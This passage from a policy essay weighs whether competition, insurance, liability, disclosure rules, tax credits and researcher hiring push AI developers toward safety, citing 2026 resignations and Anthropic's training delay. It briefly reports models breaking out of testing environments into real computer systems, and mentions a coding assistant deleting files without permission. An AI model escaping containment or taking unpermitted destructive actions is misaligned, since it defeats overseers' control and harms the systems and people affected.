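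Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more optimistic. He argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. This is plausible for faults that customers can see. For example, a coding assistant that deletes files without permission is both unsafe and annoying. Trout likewise notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product.

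Adler objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. He calls this the adoption problem, because every developer able to cause the harm has to adopt safe enough practices. A race to the top may greatly improve the average developer and still leave one careless company with a model as dangerous as the others. Adler notes that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has not claimed that a race to the top is sufficient.

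How much the least safe developer matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If four of them reduce their own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to 2.8%. The public is much safer, but most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer, and the total would still be 2% even if the other four eliminated their own risk.

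With deliberate misuse, the four careful developers may achieve almost nothing, since attackers, unlike accidents, can move to the fifth company's model.

Market pressure can reward a developer for being more careful than its rivals, but it does not stop the least careful developer from operating as long as some customers will buy from it. A company with only 5% of the market can still release a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

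### Adding reputation, staff and repeated dealings

Defenders of market pressure can reply that these models leave out many forces that would make developers careful. The race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues has no customers or employees, and its teams choose a safety level only once. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes business customers, who can pay an AI provider for extra safety training, but it explicitly assumes that the provider suffers no direct damage to its reputation and has no liability for accidents. Adding these forces changes the results, sometimes by a lot.

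In the example of the two companies deciding whether to test, both skipped the test when an unsafe release cost $45 billion. If damage to a company's reputation added another $15 billion, an untested release would have an expected first-period loss of $4 billion, while the early market share would still be worth only $1.6 billion. Both companies would then test, even if each expected the other not to. But this requires customers to punish the company for the harm it caused, and the British evidence on financial penalties suggests that customers often don't when the victims are strangers.

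Staff could change the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Suppose that careful teams attract better researchers, so that a safety level of s adds a × s to a team's capability. Its score becomes c − (1 − a)s, and the balance point becomes

s = µ/(en(1 − a)).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, a talent effect of a = 0.25 raises the safety level from 0.5 to 0.67, and a = 0.5 is enough for complete safety. With five teams, complete safety requires a = 0.8. So recruitment can offset the pressure to cut corners, but its effect has to be larger when more teams compete.

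Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can respond to one another. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then leading Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask why companies with such preferences don't stop. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the danger is high, each company wants to stop if its rival also stops, so each needs confidence that the other will stop.

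*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading AI model gets ahead of that research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, racing for ever is no longer in their interest, and they can restrain themselves without government intervention.

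This is probably the best theoretical reply to the pessimists, but it depends on the disaster ruining the companies too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care about a disaster only because they would lose future profits. A developer whose model helped criminals attack a hospital might stay in business, and the risk of losing future profits would then give it little reason to slow down.

Restraint also depends on how much companies know about each other. A developer that can keep a new model secret for months can build a large lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break an understanding to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race they modelled became more dangerous when teams knew more about their rivals, but those teams could not respond to what they learned about each other's safety choices. When companies can respond, openness usually helps. *Racing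 to Ruin* finds an exception when companies only partly trust each other, because being able to learn sooner that a rival has decided to stop can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first. If they trust each other very little, neither ever stops.

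## The view that markets need laws on insurance, disclosure and purchasing

Developers that do not trust each other may still take a precaution if the law requires it of all of them. Legislators could write the precautions into law, but AI changes quickly and most of the people who understand it work for the companies. Several scholars therefore prefer laws that make safety worth more to customers, investors and insurers, who would then press developers to be more careful. They agree with the pessimists that an unregulated market does too little to prevent harm to strangers, but they think it would do more if developers had to disclose more about their risks and pay for more of the damage.

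### Making risk visible to buyers and investors

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe AI risk as a market failure in which companies neither measure their own risks properly nor pay for their externalities. They want four groups to help correct it. Insurers can charge more for riskier systems, auditors can check developers' claims, large buyers can write safety standards into their purchasing rules, and investors can examine a company's risks before investing. None of these groups can do much without comparable facts about each developer, so Moreira Tomei and colleagues also call for standard disclosures of, for example, how a developer intends its model to behave and how it tests the model against attack.

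Their argument starts from the buyer's own interest. They write the value of an AI project to a cautious company as

E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the profit the company expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that profit (a measure of how widely it could vary) and λ is how strongly the company dislikes uncertainty. Imagine a bank that expects to gain $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $6 million and λ = 0.5. The system is worth $7 million to the bank. If an audit settles enough doubts to cut the standard deviation to $2 million, the value rises to $9 million, so the bank would pay up to $2 million more for an audited system.

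Higher insurance bills can have a similar effect. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how commercial property owners responded to rising premiums with new roofs and other improvements. These helped them negotiate better rates, though a new roof also protects the owner's own building.

A risk to outsiders doesn't change the bank's calculation, because E(X) includes only private returns. If the system also has a 1% chance of doing $300 million of damage to outsiders, the bank still values it at $9 million as long as it won't have to pay for the damage. If a court could make the bank pay in full, the expected profit falls by $3 million and the uncertainty rises. Disclosure without liability therefore mostly helps buyers protect themselves. Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

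### Rewarding companies for safety

Governments could also pay companies to protect strangers. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits, government contracts and awards for safer AI. Arbel thinks the United States is more likely to adopt these than mandates, because its politicians worry about burdening American companies that compete with China.

Arbel's main example is Volvo, which in 1959 made the three-point seat belt standard in its cars and let rivals use the design. Ford's 1956 safety campaign had failed to give it an edge over Chevrolet, and the industry believed that safety didn't sell. Volvo still became one of the world's best-known car brands, and it estimates that seat belts have since saved more than a million lives.

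The history of seat belts supports a mixture of markets and law better than it supports markets alone. Volvo could sell seat belts to the people they would save. Even so, American law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years after Volvo introduced the three-point belt, and wearing one took decades to become normal.

Arbel's proposed tax credit for customers deals more directly with harm to strangers. A business that subscribed to a certified AI service might get back 10% of what it spent. A law firm that spent $1 million a year on AI would then lose $100,000 a year if its supplier's safeguards against misuse fell short of the certification standard, even if the firm never expected to suffer from misuse itself. Foreign developers would have to meet the same standard before their American customers could claim the credit. Arbel compares this to energy-efficiency credits, which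 led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign products for the American market.

Arbel also proposes a credit for developers that spend money on safety research. His precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a credit to encourage drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed where they spent it. He thinks AI developers need a similar incentive. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

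Deciding which research should qualify for the credit is hard. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a developer might claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. Arbel replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, and that it would be irrational to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a developer doesn't need an elaborate scheme to relabel an existing project. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal have proposed audits to deal with this.

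Arbel would add a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard. He points to a voluntary programme run by the US workplace safety agency. Members receive a flag to fly, and their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. Safer workplaces were probably more likely to join, so the programme may have caused only part of the difference.

A company that lags on safety could turn down all these rewards. Arbel accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard. He hopes courts will come to treat the best developers' practices as the "reasonable care" that negligence law requires of everyone.

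### How insurers could act as regulators

If courts did hold developers to that standard, insurers would often pay. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to people who win compensation for accidents and other civil wrongs. This gives insurers a reason to make their clients more careful. In what is called regulation by insurance, insurers reduce harm by setting conditions, monitoring clients and charging risky ones more.

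Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A developer with a generous policy might test its models less thoroughly, since the insurer would pay for many of the mistakes.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can more than make up for this. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of their 2012 article, they point out that once a client has paid its premium, the insurer saves money on every accident it prevents. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they can learn which precautions work. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium and win customers from its rivals.

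Some insurers inspect their clients. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to landfills to examine how the operators built them and dispose of waste. Monitoring can work on individuals too. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers track their driving in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. Insurers also pay for research that no single client would fund, and American car insurers were running crash tests long before the government's road safety agency was.

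An insurance premium that reflects risk works much like a tax on risk. If an insurer offers a discount for sprinkler systems, clients will install one when it costs less than they would save, so the insurer does not have to decide which clients should. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as an advantage over a government rule that makes everyone buy the same equipment.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two leading critics of the idea that insurers make companies safer, argue that insurers' rules mostly correct carelessness that insurance itself causes. Correcting it makes the public no safer than it would be without insurance. They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention. An insurer that pays engineers to make a client safer can lose that client to a rival, which can offer a lower price because the client is now safer.

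Insurers can also reduce their own losses without reducing harm. They pay when a client is liable, so helping clients avoid liability may save them as much as preventing harm. Trout cites research finding that employment insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. Some insurers may even gain from extra danger. Avraham and Porat (2023) note in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that when insurers pay ransoms to hackers, the money funds more attacks, which increase the demand for insurance.

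Trout's test is whether the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard adds. To use invented figures, a developer's mistakes might cause $100 million of harm in an average year, rising to $115 million when it buys insurance and becomes less careful. If the insurer's conditions and inspections then prevent $40 million of harm, the total falls to $75 million, and insurance has made the public safer. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire that prevents $5 million of harm, the total is $110 million, which is more than without insurance.

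Insurers can help more when a company has little reason of its own to be careful. Trout therefore sees the most potential for them to help with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders, because customers do little to punish companies for these. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have led to more of it, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies safer.

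### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is a useful precedent for AI because it also deals with complex software and threats that keep changing. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials at the time hoped that insurers would use their claims records to find out which defences worked and reward companies for adopting them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, whereas a regulation could take many years to pass.

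The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen companies' security. Insurers lacked data because the law required companies to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks. Hackers also changed their methods, which made it hard to predict new claims from old ones. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

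Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A thorough inspection would have caught this, but it would have cost more and might have driven the client to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect little or no discount.

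Fear of lawsuits made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee an investigation. Those lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court, so the insurer loses evidence about which safeguards work.

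Other observers are more positive about cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, calls cyber insurance a central reason many companies have improved their security. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires.

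Insurers clearly helped some defences spread. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a fall in successful attacks would be.

Cyber insurers have also made money, even in bad years. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims across the American market came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers priced the overall risk fairly well, but he does not claim that they priced each client accurately. He also notes that they excluded or limited many catastrophic losses.

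He argues that crude premiums would still be useful for AI. A premium that rises with a developer's size and the number of people using its models would discourage it from expanding too quickly. This might make the public safer, but the premium would slow careful and careless developers alike, so no developer would gain by being more careful than its rivals.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to insure than ordinary computer systems, since experts agree even less about which safeguards work. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. Trout is more hopeful because anyone with access to an AI system can test it cheaply by attacking it, which nobody could do with an early nuclear reactor.

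### Trout's plan for catastrophic risk

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has a professional interest in a larger role for insurance. According to his 2026 article, he finished the research before joining the company, which did not fund it.

He argues that frontier developers take too little care to prevent catastrophic accidents, for several reasons. They are racing for customers, and each pays for its own safety research while its rivals share the benefit. A disaster at one company could turn the public against them all, as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power, but each would rather let the others pay to prevent it. The developer most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that covered several developers would not care which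 of them won the race, and it would benefit from safety research they could all use.

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy this kind of insurance voluntarily. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small developer has $200 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $2 million. It would not pay a $20 million premium to avoid that loss. It also would not spend $6 million a year on a safety practice that halved the risk, because the practice would prevent $10 million of expected damage but save the developer only $1 million.

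Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy insurance for the full $2 billion, and the premium equals the expected damage. The safety practice would cut the premium from $20 million to $10 million, so it would easily pay for itself. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer follows the practice. If the insurer set premiums by revenue, as many cyber insurers do, the developer would pay the same amount with or without the practice.

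The largest developers could pay much bigger judgments, and Trout thinks the AI race, shared reputation and overconfidence matter more for them. Left to themselves, they would probably use captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and have little independence from it. Outside insurers would mostly refuse to cover AI catastrophes or charge a great deal, because they have no history of claims. Trout therefore does not expect insurers to make frontier AI much safer by default.

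Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more, and the policy could not exclude harms such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Cover from captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not count. Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate covering everyday AI faults up to about $100 million. Insurers could treat that as a small new line of business and learn about the risk from claims. Under the narrow mandate, they would have to study the danger in advance because they would have billions at stake on a few clients.

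Ideally, the developers would own the insurer together, as a mutual. A mutual returns any surplus to its policyholders, so they benefit directly when it prevents an accident. Developers could lend it engineers, and they would have reason to watch each other because one careless member could cost them all money. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. In his 2026 article, Trout suggests that the US government first encourage developers to form a mutual. If they failed to, it could require them to buy cover and make insurers provide it through a joint pool.

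An insurer owned by AI developers might be too lenient with them. Trout answers that no single company would control the board, but the members might all prefer undemanding rules. He also notes that negligence law could make this worse, because courts often compare a company's behaviour with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could then limit its payouts by keeping that practice undemanding.

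Trout therefore favours strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was not negligent. That would remove the benefit of keeping standards low. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise the price of insurance so much that the rule harms the people it is meant to protect.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) also supports compulsory insurance, as an alternative to inspectors whom developers choose and pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a lenient credit-rating agency, and Weil expects developers to do the same with safety inspectors. An insurer that is too lenient, by contrast, has to pay the claims. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester, built its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who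 lost money if it approved dangerous electrical equipment.

Weil is less optimistic than Trout about extreme risks. He thinks premiums will barely reflect a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for, so he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and keep the government responsible for overseeing these dangers. But he expects better security and containment to help prevent both ordinary losses and the worst disasters.

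### Which of these laws exist

By the end of 2026, governments had done more to make developers disclose their risks than to make them pay for harm. The disclosure rules include those on safety frameworks in California, New York and the European Union. But California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A fine for damage on that scale would be less than 0.1% of the loss.

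Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to begin with disclosure, because reports can give regulators and insurers the data that cyber insurers lacked. Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California passed the first American law on reporting data breaches. A draft report by a California advisory group suggested that insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to this in a comment on the draft, since a developer that does not have to pay for a harm has no liability to insure.

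New liability laws have made less progress. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, as Tech Policy Press reported. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but they may have to prove that the developer was negligent.

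Some American states are trying outside inspection. Weil reported in July 2026 that Connecticut had passed a law creating a pilot programme with up to five approved verification organisations. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court. Virginia had ordered a study of the idea, and a California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits had failed. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Weil wants to amend it to require insurance as well.

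Compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes and Trout's mutual are both still only proposals. Meanwhile, insurance regulators have made it easier for insurers to avoid AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies.

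Arbel's safety tax credits and his plan to favour safer developers in federal purchasing are proposals too. The US government already has a lot of influence as a customer, and Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as an example of how much federal contracts can matter to a leading developer. But a government can use that influence for purposes other than safety, and a contract that rewards speed or military usefulness could lead developers to put less effort into safety.

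## Do researchers choose safer employers?

Researchers can pressure a developer without a new law. Few people can train frontier models, so a developer that loses one to a competitor also faces a stronger rival.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites several former employees who say the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei played a part.

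Outside California, employers can use non-compete clauses to make leaving harder. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that London-based Google DeepMind was using clauses of six to twelve months to keep some researchers from joining rivals. These researchers drew their normal salaries but had no active work. Because the field changes so quickly, an absence that long makes a researcher less useful to the next employer.

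Recruitment can offset the pressure to cut corners only if researchers prefer careful employers and act on that preference.

### Where researchers have gone

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also measured how many of each company's recruits stayed at least two years.

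*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures, which Zeki Data, a British company, compiled in August 2026. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. In the table, the retention figures are SignalFire's and the rest are Zeki's.

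| Developer | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | – |

Anthropic comes first in every column, but arrivals per departure is a poor measure of loyalty because it depends so much on growth. Suppose two developers each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, so their researchers are equally likely to leave. The one that doubles in size hires 1,100 people and has a ratio of 11, while the one that grows by 10% hires 200 and has a ratio of 2. Anthropic's technical staff has grown more than five times as fast as DeepMind's, which could explain much of the gap between their ratios of 22 and 2. The two figures also cover different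 periods, and DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

The figures on moves between companies have a similar weakness if they are simple counts, and SignalFire does not say whether it corrected for company size. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and the same share of each moved to the other, four people would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. But OpenAI would have to be eight times Anthropic's size for size alone to explain the whole ratio. SignalFire also expected some imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

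Retention depends less on growth, so it is probably the fairest of these measures. Anthropic kept noticeably more of its recruits than OpenAI, but only two percentage points more than DeepMind, where non-compete clauses may have kept some people from leaving. Anthropic's 80% retention rate is also based on a small and unusual group. Anyone who had been there two years by the end of 2024 had joined by the end of 2022, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and the newer ones may not stay at the same rate.

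SignalFire's next annual report (2026) did not update these figures. It did find that frontier developers were increasingly dividing their staff between departments as large technology companies do, so whatever made Anthropic's culture distinctive in 2025 may have faded somewhat.

SignalFire left xAI and DeepSeek out of its retention figures because they had not been operating for the whole period. The figures therefore don't show whether the two companies, which are among the developers outsiders have most often criticised over safety, had trouble keeping staff.

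### Safety, shares and winning

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to researchers' freedom, flexible working, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among engineers, without mentioning safety. In a 2025 article, Nolan adds that Anthropic's commitment to safety seems to have attracted some top engineers.

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other reasons for the recent departures there: cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. The last reason could discourage developers from being careful. If researchers want to work for whichever developer is ahead, one that delays a model could lose staff as well as sales.

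Some DeepMind researchers also missed open-ended science. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. The *Financial Times* reported that the new rules made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products. A researcher who left over these rules would have been rewarding openness, which helps outsiders judge safety, even if they left because they wanted to publish more.

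Google has plenty of computing power, money and prestige, so a lack of these can't explain why researchers leave DeepMind. Researchers may care more about working with colleagues they respect than about the company's prestige. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI within a day of Jumper's departure.

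According to Zeki, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If safety were the main attraction, a large majority would probably have gone to the developer with the best safety reputation. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and Mistral AI, a French company best known for its open-weight models, gained the most.

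Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic are better evidence for the safety explanation. Both companies were growing fast, trained leading models, and offered shares that could rise enormously before a stock market listing, so something else must have made Anthropic more attractive. Safety is a plausible explanation, but so are the freedom and the product that SignalFire credits. Anthropic's shares may also have had further to rise because it was the smaller company.

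Surveys of researchers could separate these motives, but only if they asked about trade-offs. Almost anyone will agree that an employer should be careful when agreeing doesn't require giving anything up. A survey could instead offer a choice between two otherwise identical jobs, say one at $2 million a year with a developer that skips outside evaluation and one at $1.5 million with a developer that undergoes it. The share of people who chose the lower salary would show how many were willing to give up $500,000 a year for a safer employer.

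Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a poor test of whether researchers join for the shares or for the company's safety reputation, because both attractions have weakened at the same time. New recruits can no longer get shares before the company goes public, and its safety reputation has suffered. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". A fall in recruitment would therefore fit both explanations, and steady recruitment would count somewhat against both. Anthropic could also lose some of its appeal without having trouble filling jobs, because people accept 95% of its offers, according to SignalFire.

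### How far pay outweighs reputation

Meta's hiring drive in 2025 tested how far money could sway researchers. Meta was building a new team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million.

Although Meta had been slow to publish a safety framework, it hired three researchers and engineers for every one it lost that year. It also attracted nearly as many people leaving DeepMind as Anthropic did. For many people, good pay can evidently make up for a weaker safety reputation. But Meta's ratio of arrivals to departures was lower than OpenAI's and far lower than Anthropic's, despite its enormous offers. A researcher who turned Meta down may have cared about safety or expected shares in Anthropic or OpenAI to be worth more.

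OpenAI has also used money to keep people. Some of its top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year by 2025. When its co-founder Ilya Sutskever started a competitor called Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI reportedly offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to stop them from joining him, according to Nolan.

These offers reveal a gap in the argument for a race to the top. Amodei expects a company that loses recruits over a safety practice to take more interest in adopting it, but the company can offer recruits more money instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 important researchers will leave unless their employer lets outsiders evaluate a model, but that each would stay for an extra $5 million. The employer would rather pay them this $100 million than lose $1 billion in sales because the evaluation delayed the model,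 but it would agree to an evaluation that cost only $40 million. Pressure from researchers, like pressure from rivals, therefore seems most likely to spread the cheaper safety practices.

A careless developer can also recruit people who don't object. If a fifth of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data refused to work for it at any salary, it could still choose from more than 16,000 others. The refusals would hurt it much more if they came from the far smaller number of people who can lead the training of a frontier model.

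### What changed after researchers resigned

Some researchers have said they left an AI developer because of safety concerns. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He said OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and he joined Anthropic. The optimistic theory predicts moves like this, in which a developer loses a leading researcher to a rival with a better safety reputation.

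OpenAI responded by disbanding Leike's team and moving the remaining researchers to other groups. Later that month, its board set up a safety and security committee that included Altman. The committee could have improved decisions about releases, but it did not replace a team that worked only on the problem.

Anthropic has lost people too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). His resignation did not prevent Anthropic from loosening its commitment to delay dangerous development that same month.

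Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reported that his announcement prompted a large number of messages inside the company.

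Coxon's choices are unusually good evidence that safety can decide where a researcher works. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its safety reputation. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. So leaving cost him money, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

But Coxon left the industry rather than move to a more careful developer. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners. All the frontier developers are racing, so none of them could attract a researcher with that worry simply by testing its models more thoroughly.

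Four days after he left, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company also promised to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

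These steps are significant sacrifices. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less clear whether Coxon influenced these steps. Amodei described the delay as proactive, and Anthropic had started to change course before the resignation. It had paused some tests in the summer after its models broke out of their testing environments and got into real computer systems, and it had said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

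Coxon was sceptical about how much companies would do for their staff. Speaking at Stanford three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, he said that they "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus, according to Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. If he is right, developers fear losing researchers but have found that they can keep most of them with reassuring statements. Anthropic's delay is better than a statement because it gives up time and engineers that the company could have used to compete. Coxon thought that pressure on governments would achieve more than protests aimed at companies.

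### Leaving or staying

A careful researcher who resigns may leave the old employer more dangerous than before. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes those most likely to complain. Suppose that five of the nine people who decide on a developer's releases want more testing. If two of those five resign and the company replaces them with people who want to release sooner, a five-to-four majority for more testing becomes a six-to-three majority against it. Losing careful people hurts a laggard most, because it probably has few to begin with and will struggle to attract more.

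The effect of a resignation depends on the researcher's job. Leike worked on safety, so his departure made OpenAI less able to deal with dangerous models and probably did little to slow it down. Coxon helped to train models, so his departure slowed Anthropic slightly and did not directly affect its safety research. A worried researcher whose work makes models more capable therefore has a stronger case for leaving than one who tests them.

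Staying also has a downside, because careful employees can make a company look respectable, which reassures customers and officials and helps it recruit. Anthropic's safety researchers had helped build the safety reputation that attracted Coxon, whom the company then employed to work on pretraining. A safety researcher at a company that lags on safety could help it in the same way while having little influence over its decisions.

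Some people stay and criticise their employer in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for the problem. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. His position gives such a warning more weight than an outsider's. But State of AI points out that warnings about extinction have also been good for Anthropic's brand, so even this kind of criticism can make the company more respectable.

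Researchers who leave to start a safer company can make the race more dangerous by adding another competitor, unless the company is very cautious. Funding is available for new competitors. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

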